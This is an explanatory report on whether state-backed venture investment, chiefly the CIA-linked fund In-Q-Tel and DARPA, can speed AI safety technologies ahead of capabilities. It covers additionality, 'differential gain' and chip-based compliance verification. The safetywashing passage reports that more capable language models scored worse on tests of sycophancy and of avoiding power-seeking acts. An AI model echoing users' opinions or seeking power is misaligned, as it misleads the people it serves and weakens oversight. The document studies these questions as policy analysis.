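# Can state-backed venture investment steer AI toward safer technologies?

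## What a safety-differentiated technology is and how public investment might favour it

State-backed venture investment is public money that a government body, or a fund it finances, puts into young companies in return for shares or similar rights. Most of it has gone to defence, energy and general economic growth. The American intelligence agencies have worked with a fund of this kind, In-Q-Tel, since 1999, and the UK now has one for artificial intelligence (AI). A government could in principle give such a fund the narrower job of speeding up technologies that reduce the dangers of AI, so that these technologies arrive before the capabilities that make them necessary.

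A safety-differentiated technology reduces the risks of AI more than it speeds up the capabilities that create them. The comparison matters because almost anything that makes an AI model more reliable reduces some risk, and it usually makes the model easier to sell as well.

### How venture investment works

A young company with a prototype and hardly any revenue can rarely borrow, so it sells shares. Suppose the founders and an investor agree that the company is worth 15 million, and the investor puts in 5 million. The company is now worth 20 million on paper, and the investor owns a quarter of it. If the work goes well, the company raises a larger round at a higher price a year or two later. The new investors get new shares, so everyone else owns a smaller percentage, which they hope is worth more. Investors usually bargain for extra rights, such as a board seat or first claim on whatever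 is left if the company fails.

Venture investors see no return until an exit, when a larger company buys the start-up or the start-up lists its shares on a stock exchange. Most start-ups never manage either at a good price. For example, a fund might put 2 million into each of 25 companies. Fifteen fail, nine give back what the fund paid, and one returns 100 million, fifty times the fund's stake. The fund has turned 50 million into 118 million, but without that one company it would have lost most of its money. Venture investors therefore look for companies that could become enormous and turn down those with a small, certain market, such as a company selling a tool that a dozen AI laboratories and two regulators badly need but nobody else will buy.

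Besides buying shares in companies, governments can fund technology through grants, contracts and prizes. With a grant, the state pays for work and requires little in return except reports. With a contract, it buys something it has specified. With a prize, it pays whoever succeeds, so entrants have to find their own money first. With shares, the state profits if the company grows and may get a say in how it runs, but it has not bought a particular product, and the company may end up serving whichever customers pay best. The usual argument for public venture investment is that many young companies run out of money in the "valley of death", the stage between a working prototype and steady sales.

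### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential will probably not hold everywhere, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. Governments have more influence over how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order. Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others, and called this "differential technological development". For example, vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons. The paper also put superintelligent AI among the technologies worth having early, since it would help against other risks. Many people who now use the idea would class superintelligent AI as a danger, which is a reason to be cautious about how firmly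 technologies can be sorted.

Twenty years later Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for funders and regulators, and named government research funding as one of the tools. The approach depends on predicting what a technology will do and being able to speed up or delay its arrival, and they found that both are sometimes possible. They also distinguished safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* illustrates these categories. A safety technology modifies the risky one, as carbon capture modifies a coal plant. A defensive technology limits the damage without changing the risky technology. A substitute gives the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does.

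One of Sandberg's examples shows that inventing a safety technology can achieve little on its own. From the 1960s the United States fitted its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks meant to prevent unauthorised use. The armed forces resented them, installation lagged for years, and the codes may have been set to all zeros.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, brought the idea to the start-up world. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) proposed "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised or differential. According to 80,000 Hours, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First then launched a programme inspired by the essay. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023), by the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, welcomed the vision but objected that Buterin never explained how to make safety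 and security more profitable. Both are largely public goods, which markets undersupply, and appealing to builders' values does not change their prices.

Buterin later called a different objection the most compelling. If strong AI is only a few years away, there is no time to build all the defences, so someone must also slow the dangerous work. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) largely accepted this and proposed legal liability and, if that proved too weak, controls built into AI chips. Neither is an investment programme, although the second would require someone to build the chips.

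### The products a fund could buy into

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) groups technical work into three broad areas, which are assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. A venture fund, however, has to invest in a company with something to sell rather than in a research area, and a few kinds of product come up repeatedly.

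Interpretability tools show what happens inside an AI model and why it gives its outputs. The start-up Goodfire released one, Ember, in December 2024. It let developers find patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, and strengthen or weaken those patterns to change the model's behaviour.

People often confuse two meanings of "verification". Formal verification is mathematical proof that software or hardware meets a stated specification. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers proved in 2009 that its code meets its specification. Such a proof covers only what the specification covers, and nobody has written a specification for "this language model behaves well". Compliance verification uses technical methods to check, on behalf of a regulator or a treaty partner, what AI developers do with their chips and models. In December 2025 Nvidia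 disclosed optional software that estimates which country a chip is in from the delay in its signals to the company's servers. Buterin sketches a much stronger measure, so far only an idea, in which industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permission every week. There would be no practical way to authorise one machine without authorising all of them.

Secure hardware means chips designed to block certain kinds of attack, protect a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or prove which computations they ran. Arm's Morello board, a 2022 prototype, stops programs from accessing memory they have no permission to use, which prevents a common kind of hack. Compliance checks depend on such hardware because a chip's location report is unreliable if its owner can forge it.

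### Why private investors may stay away

A company can charge only for the benefits its customers receive. Nielsen points to the makers of the Covid-19 vaccines, who captured almost none of the value they created. The gap between value created and value captured could be wider with AI, since the worst harms would fall on people who never bought anything from the developer or from the maker of the safety tool. Compliance verification is the extreme case because its natural customer is a regulator or treaty body that may not exist yet. If it doesn't, an investor has to bet that the legislation will pass as well as that the company will succeed.

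Markets reward some investment in AI safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a supply chain in which firms build products on a provider's AI model. Unsafe behaviour costs those firms money, so they will pay more for a safer model, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety. Competition among the firms generally increases that investment. Audits and fines increase it further at no public expense, but they reduce profits, which might slow adoption. Subsidies increase both safety investment and profits, at taxpayers' expense. The market incentive covers only harms that raise the firms' own costs, so a bank will pay for a model that does not insult its customers but has much less reason to pay for one that is harder to misuse in a biology laboratory.

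*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds a second reason for doubt. Exploratory safety research has high upfront fixed costs, and competitors benefit from its results, so firms probably do too little of it. This argument does not apply in the same way to incremental work on existing methods, and it is unclear how much of each kind the world will need.

This is the standard argument for public research grants, but it is a much weaker argument for buying shares. A share is worth something only if the company keeps a good part of the benefit. As more of a safety technology's benefit goes to outsiders, the case for public support grows stronger, but the case for providing it as venture capital grows weaker. This leaves a public venture fund with a fairly narrow range of tools that greatly benefit outsiders but also have a paying customer, such as a lender that must explain its decisions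 or a cloud provider that fears theft. Some established companies already invest in such tools through corporate venture capital, so even there a public fund cannot assume it would be the only investor.

### What the economics of clean technology adds

Economists have modelled how climate policy can steer research. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) describes an economy that makes its final good from a "dirty" input and a "clean" one, and researchers choose which kind of machine to improve. Improving an established technology with a big market is more profitable, so without intervention they keep working on the dirty machines. If the clean input substitutes well enough for the dirty one, temporary intervention is enough. Once clean technology has caught up, researchers keep improving it because it is profitable, and the subsidy can end.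 The best policy combines a carbon tax with research subsidies, and delaying it makes the later transition longer and growth slower. An earlier version of the paper found that with good enough substitutes, action by the richer countries alone might avert disaster.

The result depends on one technology substituting for another, but most AI safety tools supplement the systems they are used with. An interpretability tool does not replace a language model the way a solar panel replaces a coal plant. Under the theory, researchers would have no reason to keep working on such tools after the subsidy stops, unless regulators or customers required them. Secure processors fit the theory better because a safer chip can replace an ordinary one.

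Research subsidies are also only half of the recommended policy. The other half is a carbon tax. The equivalent for AI would be a charge on risky AI, through liability or a tax on computing power, and an investment fund cannot impose such a charge.

### Did the money add anything?

Additionality is the investment or progress that happens because of public money and would not have happened without it. For money alone, the formula is short:

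Additionality = private money with the public investment + public money − private money without the public investment

Suppose a firm that would have raised 20 million from private investors receives 5 million from the state. If private investors then put in 15 million, additionality is zero, because the firm has the same 20 million it would have had anyway. Economists call this replacement of private money with public money crowding out. If private investors still put in 20 million, additionality is 5 million. If they put in 24 million, it is 9 million. Private investors may put in more because they take a public award or investment as a sign of quality, which is known as a certification effect.

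The 20 million is the hardest figure to estimate, because nobody observes what private investors would have done. Economists who have studied government funds in Canada and elsewhere disagree about how often crowding out occurs. The result also depends on whether one measures funding for the firm or for the whole field. The extra 4 million in the third case may have come out of a rival safety start-up's next round, in which case the field has gained less than the firm. Extra money also does not guarantee extra progress. If only a few hundred people can do the work, part of the money goes into higher salaries for them.

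Nearly all outcome studies face a similar difficulty. Suppose a fund backs 10 of 100 applicants, and five years later 6 of those 10 are still in business, compared with 30 of the other 90. The fund's money and advice may have helped (a treatment effect), or the fund may have picked the ten best companies, which would have survived anyway (a selection effect). These survival rates alone cannot separate the two effects. Choosing recipients by lottery would separate them, and so would comparing applicants who just cleared a scoring threshold with those who just missed it, provided the two groups are otherwise alike. Grant programmes that score applications allow this second comparison. Venture funds choose by judgement and negotiation and rarely leave a clean comparison group, so the evidence on them tends to be weaker, although they are the instrument of most interest here.

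### Months gained for safety, months gained for capability

A fund could pass the test of additionality and still speed up the wrong thing. A second quantity is needed:

Differential gain = months by which the safety tool comes forward − months by which risky capability comes forward

If public money makes an interpretability tool available 8 months earlier, and what engineers learn from the tool makes more dangerous models arrive 2 months earlier, the differential gain is 6 months. If the same insights help engineers train much better models, so that the more dangerous models arrive 10 months earlier, the differential gain is minus 2 months.

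Human-feedback training is a real example of the second case. It teaches a model from people's judgements of its answers, and safety researchers did much to develop it. It made models more polite, more obedient and less likely to produce abuse, but it also made them useful enough to become products. In 2022 OpenAI reported that its raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT, which relied on the same method, was released later that year. People still disagree about whether the method has a positive differential gain. Both sides have a reasonable case, since a model that ignores instructions has its own dangers, but teaching models to follow them attracts a great deal of investment.

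*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested for this entanglement. The team collected dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and extracted the single factor that best explained the differences between models (about 71% of the variation among chat models). They used this factor to give each model a capability score, then calculated how closely the models' rankings on various safety tests matched their rankings by capability. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the team treated any correlation below 40% as low.

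| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences between answers | 62.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking acts in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |

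So a developer could get better results on several "safety" tests just by training a larger model, a practice Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". More capable models did worse on the last two tests, so progress there would probably not come from scale alone. The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of topic. For calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, Ren and colleagues found a correlation with accuracy of 20.1% on one common measure and 95.5% on another.

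A public fund that makes milestone payments when a company's product raises a TruthfulQA score may be paying for an improvement that the next generation of models would have brought without the funding. But the study does not provide a value for either term of the formula. A correlation across models shows what a test tracks, not whether a particular research project sped up capability. A low correlation with capability does not by itself make a test useful. The study covered models from early 2024 and before, and current ones may behave differently.

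More recent work mostly models this uncertainty to see how much it matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) concludes that capability spillovers from safety research matter because they change how burdensome a rule is, and therefore which allocations of computing power a regulator can accept. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that uncertainty about how productive safety research is can reverse the effect of a policy. In its simulations, when safety research was a quarter as productive as the fitted value, a ceiling on risk raised the chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points, while a pause that let safety work continue lowered it by 20.5. The ceiling slows development, and a smaller monthly risk over a longer period can add up to a larger total risk. Both papers study rules rather than investments, but if a policy's effect can reverse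 depending on a parameter that nobody has measured, a fund should not be confident about whether its own investments raise or lower risk.

No one can measure a real company's differential gain as a number of months, because both the safety term and the capability term compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The safety term is easier to estimate because it concerns one product, whose rivals an analyst can study, while the capability term includes effects on every laboratory that reads the company's papers or hires its engineers.

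The two terms also affect each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which safety research extends a "safety range" and general AI research extends a "capability frontier". If developers move through each level of capability twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the systems at that level for safety work. Faster capability growth therefore shrinks the safety term, which simple subtraction doesn't account for. Subtraction also leaves out deadlines, although a tool that arrives in 2031 instead of 2032 achieves little if the danger it addresses arrived in 2028.

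We can sometimes judge roughly whether a technology will increase or reduce risk overall. Sandberg argues that a technology's effects are easier to anticipate when the risks follow from its defining features, when it improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly or under control. A safety technology is also easier to evaluate if its effects are mainly direct. General-purpose technologies are harder to judge because their effects are unpredictable and mixed. By these standards, a chip that blocks a known class of memory attack is fairly likely to reduce risk. Interpretability is harder to judge because understanding a model helps anyone who wants to improve it, whatever their purpose.

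### Questions for the cases, and the time available

With no way to compute differential gain, the record of real programmes has to answer rougher questions:

1. Did the investor choose well? Governments that try to pick winners, meaning particular companies or technologies to support, risk choosing badly or for political reasons.
2. Did its money add anything, or would the company have raised the same amount and built the same thing without it?
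3. Did the product reach use? A prototype on a shelf protects nobody.
4. Did safety gain more than capability?

Defence and energy programmes provide a good deal of evidence on the first three, but they had years to work, and AI may not allow that. A venture fund typically runs for about ten years, and a company often goes eighteen months between funding rounds. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, reports that AI "time horizons" are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's largely software tasks. At that rate, time horizons would double five times in eighteen months, growing 32-fold from 27 hours to about five months of full-time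 work. Over the life of a fund, the same calculation gives a factor of about ten billion, which nobody should treat as a forecast.

Some forecasters expect the decisive period very soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Progress in practice may be slower. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations in METR's tests of judgement, and staff found none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at an 80% success rate, estimates of task length extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times the length OpenAI sees in its internal work.

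At a doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about eighteen months, or one funding round, rather than a refutation. Naam also finds that from June to October, OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. This slowdown would matter more if it lasted, but it covers only a few months.

For safety, when a product is first used matters more than when the investor exits. A public fund can wait until the late 2030s for its profit if the product is in use by 2028. Interpretability software can plausibly meet such a date, and AI that writes code and proofs shortens the work on formal verification. But a new processor still has to be designed, manufactured and adopted by companies that are content with the chips they have. This is awkward for an investor, because secure hardware has the clearest claim to being safety-differentiated but is also the slowest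 to arrive.

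## In-Q-Tel: investing on behalf of intelligence agencies

In the late 1990s, commercial software was improving faster than the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) could buy it, and many of the companies writing it had never considered selling to the government. The CIA's account of its response, *In-Q-Tel*, credits the idea of a new kind of partnership to Ruth David, then the agency's deputy director for science and technology. A small team spent four months of 1998 testing the idea with venture investors, executives and congressional staff. Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of the defence company Lockheed Martin, founded In-Q-Tel as an independent non-profit corporation in February 1999. It signed its first contract with the CIA in March and had about $28 million to spend in its first year. The "Q" comes from the gadget-maker in the James Bond films.

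The CIA wrote an unusual contract with In-Q-Tel, outside federal purchasing rules, because those rules impose costs that small companies often refuse to take on. In-Q-Tel could negotiate ordinary commercial terms, let its partners keep their intellectual property and make deals without the CIA's approval. In return, it would do only unclassified work at first and would mainly invest in technology that private buyers also wanted. Information security was among the first needs the CIA listed, so In-Q-Tel sought protective technology from the start, although mostly to protect the CIA itself.

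### From a stated need to a product in use

In-Q-Tel's staff start with an agency's problem and look for companies that might solve it, rather than waiting for founders to write in. Steve Bowsher, now the chief executive, joined in 2006 and trained associates to search trade news and telephone promising companies, because an investor who reads only the proposals that arrive cannot tell whether better ones exist. *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (2025), by the journalist Erik German, reports that the staff now look into about 1,000 companies a year. Jenny Irvine, a vice president, says in Aerospace America's *Not-for-Profit Serves as Strategic Investor to Bridge Government Capability Gaps* (2026) that they invest in around 80.

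Engineers vet each company before In-Q-Tel invests. One chief executive described this as having "a bunch of PhDs sitting in my office for two or three months". Staff also examine the company's finances and security.

In-Q-Tel then buys a small stake, usually alongside private venture firms. *Public-private Partnership Mission Investing In Medical Technology* (Rubinson, 2026) puts the typical share purchase at $250,000 to $500,000, with no control over the company. In-Q-Tel also offers technology development agreements of up to $5 million, which pay the company to adapt its product to what the agency needs. A customer paying $3 million for a modified product has far more say over what a company's engineers build than an investor who owns 1% of the company.

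After that an agency runs a pilot, and if the pilot goes well the agency may adopt the product.

Keyhole is the best-known example. In 2003 In-Q-Tel invested in this small mapping company, which wanted to build a tool for the National Imagery and Mapping Agency. By In-Q-Tel's account, the agency was using Keyhole's technology to support American troops in Iraq within weeks. Google later bought the company, and two years after In-Q-Tel's investment it released a commercial version called Google Earth. Keyhole could move this quickly because it already had working technology and needed a customer more than years of research. It is unclear from this case whether Google Earth would exist without In-Q-Tel, and Keyhole is an obvious example to choose in hindsight because it succeeded.

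Altaeros had a worse start. It made a tethered balloon that carries a communications antenna and flies without the round-the-clock crew such balloons normally need. A government agency that was spending millions on a less capable system came to watch a demonstration at an old mining site, where the balloon ripped apart. In-Q-Tel's chief of staff, Yan Zheng, told German that the deal seemed lost, but the agency suggested buying stronger fabric from one of the military's two suppliers instead of making everything in-house. Altaeros did so and the balloon worked. A private investor could have supplied more money, but probably not that advice. An interpretability start-up could get similar help from an AI developer that tries the tool on its own models and explains where it fails.

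In-Q-Tel will also back companies in markets that most venture investors consider too small. Zheng said a company that might not even double its investors' money is acceptable if the government gets a product. Bounce Imaging, for example, makes a ball covered in cameras that police or special forces can throw into a room. It had sales of about $1 million a year before In-Q-Tel invested in 2018, and in 2025 it expected $15 million. Peter Hadrovic, whose company makes a radio that clips onto a back tooth, said the device would not exist without In-Q-Tel. His claim is weak evidence because he has reason to be grateful, but these companies are still better evidence of additionality than Keyhole, since it is harder to think of who else would have funded them. They also resemble a company making an AI safety tool that only a dozen laboratories need.

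In-Q-Tel looks for technology that agencies can use within 36 months, according to Business Insider's *Some of the people investing the CIA's money in startups*. That is quick for government, but AI time horizons would double ten times in that period at the rate METR measured, one doubling every 3.6 months. A fund for AI safety would therefore need a larger share of investments like Keyhole, whose product was nearly ready.

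### The fund's own figures

In-Q-Tel had made more than 850 investments by 23 April 2026, over 725 of them in the United States. The CIA was at first its only partner, but by then it also worked with many other American agencies and the British and Australian intelligence services. It receives about $100 million of public money a year. It does not publish the total it has invested, which Fortune estimated from tax filings to be at least $1.8 billion.

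The founders hoped that In-Q-Tel would eventually support itself. Some of its investments have been very profitable, including an early one in the data company Palantir, but Sherwood News' *Inside the CIA's Portfolio* found that In-Q-Tel would have lost money in 12 of 13 years without government grants. Its net assets still grew from about $100 million in 2011 to $930 million at the end of 2023. A government that copies the model should expect to keep funding it.

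Bowsher says profit is not In-Q-Tel's main goal. The fund counts pilots and adoptions, and it has long advertised how much private money is invested alongside its own. The lawyer Jeffrey Smith gave early figures to a National Academies meeting (Smith, 2014, in *In-Q-Tel, Strategic Investor for the CIA*). Later figures come from the fund's executives and its web page *Who We Are*.

| Date | Source | Piloted | Adopted | Private money per In-Q-Tel dollar |
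|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Smith | over 70% | – | $11 |
| 2020 | An executive quoted by Sherwood News | 70% | about half | – |
| By April 2024 | In-Q-Tel | over 75% | about 50% | $28 |
| 2025 | German | – | – | about $40 |
| 2026 | Irvine in Aerospace America | about 70% | about 50% | – |

The adoption rate is the most useful of these figures because it concerns whether agencies use the products. As Irvine points out, half is high for such young companies. But all of these figures come from In-Q-Tel or people speaking for it, and "adopted" could mean anything from one office with a licence to a system that thousands of analysts depend on. In-Q-Tel also chooses companies to fit needs that agencies have already described, so we should expect a high rate. Some of those agencies might have found and bought the same products a year later without any investment. Additionality depends on how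 much sooner the investment got the products to them, which nobody has measured.

### Why $40 of private money is not $40 of additionality

Private investors reportedly put in about $40 for each In-Q-Tel dollar. If In-Q-Tel's money were the cause of that investment, and the whole $100 million went into companies, it would be generating $4 billion of private investment a year.

Suppose In-Q-Tel puts $500,000 into a company and private investors put in $20 million, a ratio of 40 to 1. Additionality is the investment the company would not have received without In-Q-Tel. If private investors would have supplied the whole $20.5 million anyway, additionality is zero. If they would have invested $20 million with or without In-Q-Tel, additionality is $500,000. If they would have stopped at $12 million without In-Q-Tel's approval, it is $8.5 million. The ratio is the same in all three cases because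 it leaves out what private investors would have done without In-Q-Tel, so it can't be used to measure additionality.

The ratio of private to public money can even be highest where public money is needed least, because the easiest way to get a high ratio is to put a small cheque into a company that private investors are already competing to fund. A fund that rescued an unfashionable start-up by paying for half of its round would have a ratio of only 1 to 1. In-Q-Tel's ratio also rose from 11 to about 40 in eleven years while its pilot rate hardly changed. Larger private funding rounds could produce that rise without any change in what In-Q-Tel does.

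Some certification effect probably exists. Paul Kwan of the venture firm General Catalyst told German that the technical vetting is gruelling but worth it for the "stamp of approval", and his firm has invested alongside In-Q-Tel several times after noticing its early picks. Kwan's explanation makes sense, since private funds rarely have the staff to spend months testing a product. It would also apply to AI safety tools, because few investors can tell whether an interpretability method works or only demonstrates well. Nobody knows how many of the 40 dollars this effect explains.

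### What outside reviewers found

Congress was suspicious of In-Q-Tel from the beginning and ordered an independent assessment, Business Executives for National Security's *Accelerating the Acquisition and Implementation of New Technologies for Intelligence* (2001). The panel consisted of 30 people from technology, finance and law. Several began as sceptics and asked why taxpayers should fund a competitor to private investors, but they ended up in favour. In about two years, In-Q-Tel had evaluated over 750 proposals, selected 23 projects and started three pilots, including an electronic briefing tool used for the president-elect. The panel considered this good progress by private-sector standards.

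The panel worried mainly about the CIA. A new product needed approval from as many as six formal boards before it could join the agency's computer systems. Analysts learned more about In-Q-Tel from the press than from their own managers, and the office meant to introduce it to users put more effort into oversight. Some staff resented In-Q-Tel's funding, and others distrusted anything the agency had not invented. The panel complained that In-Q-Tel was being judged by a process it did not control. The armed forces similarly resisted locks on nuclear weapons, and a laboratory's engineers could resist an AI safety tool if they found that it slowed them down.

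The panel also wanted performance measures that everyone involved would accept. In-Q-Tel had already tried two sets since 1999, and neither had kept up with changes in the organisation, according to Government Executive's *CIA startup technology firm gets cautious thumbs-up* (2001). The panel's review was the fourth in two years.

Three years later Michael Belko, an Air Force captain, interviewed 13 of the fund's companies for his master's thesis, *Government Venture Capital* (2004). He asked whether In-Q-Tel had created business relationships that would not have existed otherwise, and what else the companies got from it. Some had not been looking for government customers. Others had a suitable product but could not find the right person inside the intelligence agencies to show it to. The companies valued the money, the introductions and especially the technical validation.

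The interviews are good evidence of how In-Q-Tel helps, but much weaker evidence of how much it helps. In-Q-Tel's staff helped arrange them, all the companies had received its money, and Belko had no comparison group. A company that In-Q-Tel turned down might have reached the CIA by another route, but it would not have been among the 13.

RAND's *Venture Capital and Strategic Investment for Developing Government Mission Capabilities* (2014) compared In-Q-Tel with two imitators, the Army's OnPoint Technologies and the mapping agency's Rosettex, and found that all three gave government missions at least as much weight as financial returns and relied on flexible contracts. Taking part in deals also showed officials what was happening in the technology market. Bowsher makes the same point about In-Q-Tel. A CIA science director told him that its great merit was "no surprises", because its staff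 had usually briefed the director on a new technology months before it mattered. A government trying to keep up with AI might want such early notice even if none of its investments succeeded.

The RAND team also built an economic model of how much of its budget a fund should reserve for prototypes that suit the government. This matters because a company chooses between adapting its product for the state and developing it for private buyers, and equity investment alone gives it little reason to choose the state. But the team acknowledged that it had not examined enough of the funds' operating records to judge whether any of them met its objective.

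No published study appears to compare In-Q-Tel's companies with similar companies it did not fund. *Government Contracting and Venture Capital Exit Outcomes* (2025) examines a related question, how government contracts affect the exits of venture-backed companies in general. The gap is remarkable after 27 years and more than 850 investments, and In-Q-Tel could help to fill it. Its staff write up companies that they examine and reject, so it should have records on a natural comparison group. The comparison would omit secret investments, and the rejected companies would differ from the chosen ones in ways that are hard to adjust for, but it would still be more informative than the leverage ratio.

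### Former officials in private venture firms

The nearest causal evidence concerns former government employees who moved into venture capital, rather than public money. *From D.C. to VC* (Eliet-Doillet, 2025) traced 416 former federal employees who joined 340 venture firms and became lead partners or directors for 1,057 start-ups. The study counts In-Q-Tel as a government employer, and a substantial number of the 416 had worked there.

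Former officials may join the investment firms with the best start-ups, so comparing start-ups with and without a former official would mislead. Eliet-Doillet therefore used the 35-day government shutdown that began in December 2018, which left many federal employees without pay. Some agencies lost far more skilled staff than usual. Eliet-Doillet measured each agency's extra departures and weighted them by the share of its contracts that went to a start-up's industry. This showed which start-ups suddenly had more relevant former officials available to them for reasons unrelated to their quality. Among 601 deals in the following year, having a former official as lead investor or director raised a start-up's federal awards by roughly $1 million over five years. The average across the main sample was $0.26 million.

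The method works only if the shutdown changed awards solely through hiring. That is debatable, since the agencies that lost staff were also giving out awards.

The evidence is weaker for a second result, often cited with the first, that start-ups with a former official were about 8 percentage points more likely to raise another round. This estimate comes from a comparison of 6,647 deals, adjusted for the fund, industry, year and stage. The comparison does not use the shutdown, so unmeasured differences in quality could explain the result. Eliet-Doillet found no difference in the chance of a major success, meaning a stock market listing or a sale for more than the company had raised.

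After a venture firm hired a former official, the companies it newly backed went on to win more awards, while companies already in its portfolio showed no reliable gain. This suggests that former officials help firms choose companies but do little to improve them afterwards. The estimates for existing companies are imprecise, however, so mentoring may still have some benefit. Contacts also seem to matter. Former officials are barred from lobbying their old unit for a year, and awards from that unit began only after the ban ended.

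The screening result is encouraging for In-Q-Tel, whose engineers and agency contacts should give it the same advantage in choosing companies. But this is a selection effect, so the result is evidence that a public fund can choose well, and only weak evidence about whether its money makes a difference to those companies.

Researchers also could not simply repeat the study on In-Q-Tel's own portfolio. The public database of federal awards leaves out contracts paid for from intelligence budgets, which are the outcome In-Q-Tel cares about most.

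### Secrecy and the trustees

In-Q-Tel announced its 800th investment in 2025, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that hundreds of its investments remain secret. Outsiders learn some details from its tax returns, which it must file publicly as a non-profit. One return listed a $1.6 million payment to Wickr, an encrypted messaging company, for development work, but Dugan (2021) remarked in Fortune that such a figure does not show what the money paid for.

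Secrecy makes conflicts of interest at In-Q-Tel harder to assess. In 2016 The Wall Street Journal found that nearly half of In-Q-Tel's 11 trustees had a financial connection to a company the fund had invested in, according to Business Insider. One of the Journal's examples was Forterra, which received money from In-Q-Tel, developed tools for the military and began to win government contracts. According to an account of the investigation on the military news site SOFREP, In-Q-Tel also checks almost all its investment decisions with the CIA. The founding agreement did not require this, and the practice makes the fund look less independent than its officials suggest.

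If the CIA wants trustees who understand the technology industry, many of them will own parts of it, so a connection does not prove favouritism. Outsiders can normally check whether such people stepped aside from a decision, but here they often cannot find out that there was a decision. When German raised the criticism of In-Q-Tel's board and of its chief executive's $2 million salary, Sue Gordon, the CIA officer who led the effort to start In-Q-Tel, replied that the head of the arms maker Northrop Grumman earns far more, and that reporters "don't write the story of what exists because of it". Her complaint about the coverage is fair, but it does not address the conflicts of interest.

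This problem would be worse for an AI safety fund. Few people can judge the technology, and many of them work for, or own shares in, the laboratories whose models the funded tools would inspect. A trustee with a large stake in a laboratory has a reason to favor tools that make its models easier to sell over tools that help a regulator check on it.

### Does an intelligence agency want the same safety as the public?

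AI now accounts for the largest share of In-Q-Tel's active portfolio. Most of the AI companies that Sherwood News describes sell products that add capabilities, such as running models, analysing satellite images or reading emotion in a voice. A few sell something closer to safety. Fiddler AI makes software that monitors models in use and helps explain their outputs. GetReal Security, which The Washington Times listed among the 2025 investments, detects deepfakes. In-Q-Tel had also invested in protective technology earlier, through network security companies such as FireEye and ArcSight.

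Fiddler shows how far the interests of the two customers overlap. On its website, the company promises transparency and less discrimination. It also offers the military better monitoring of models "across different battlefield environments" to improve targeting. The product may be much the same for both, since a bank and an air force both need to know when a model has started to make mistakes. Whether this reduces risk depends on what the model is for. A more reliable targeting system may hit fewer of the wrong people, but commanders may also let it make more decisions because it is more reliable.

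The overlap is larger on security. Intelligence agencies worry about stolen models, tampering and hidden instructions at least as much as anyone, and they will pay for protection before ordinary companies feel the need. Because In-Q-Tel prefers products with a commercial market, that protection can then reach other buyers. This part of In-Q-Tel's approach carries over best to secure hardware.

The interests of intelligence agencies and the public differ over disclosure. The public benefits when someone who finds a dangerous flaw in a widely used model tells the developer and other users. An agency may prefer to keep quiet, either to hide a weakness in its own systems or to exploit one in someone else's. It also has no particular reason to pay for tools that would let citizens or courts examine how it uses AI.

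Compliance verification is probably the worst fit for In-Q-Tel's funding. A device that checks how a country uses its AI chips is useful in a treaty only if both sides trust it enough to install it, and Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust one from a company backed by the CIA's fund. In-Q-Tel could still finance ways for the United States to monitor other countries on its own.

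## DARPA: explainable AI and formally verified software

In-Q-Tel invests in companies that already have something close to a product. Much of the technology that might make AI safer is far from that stage. The American government often funds such early work on military technology through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays universities, companies and research institutes to attempt difficult projects. DARPA takes no shares, so it doesn't profit from any business that results.

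Unlike a venture investor, DARPA can therefore pay for technology that nobody could sell. But it owns no part of any company afterwards, so it has little influence over whether anyone turns the research into a product.

### How DARPA buys research

President Eisenhower's administration founded DARPA in 1958 to "prevent technological surprise". Fuchs (2019), who studies technology policy at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts it with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity that lets its scientists choose their own questions. DARPA starts from a mission and gives its staff a great deal of power over the work.

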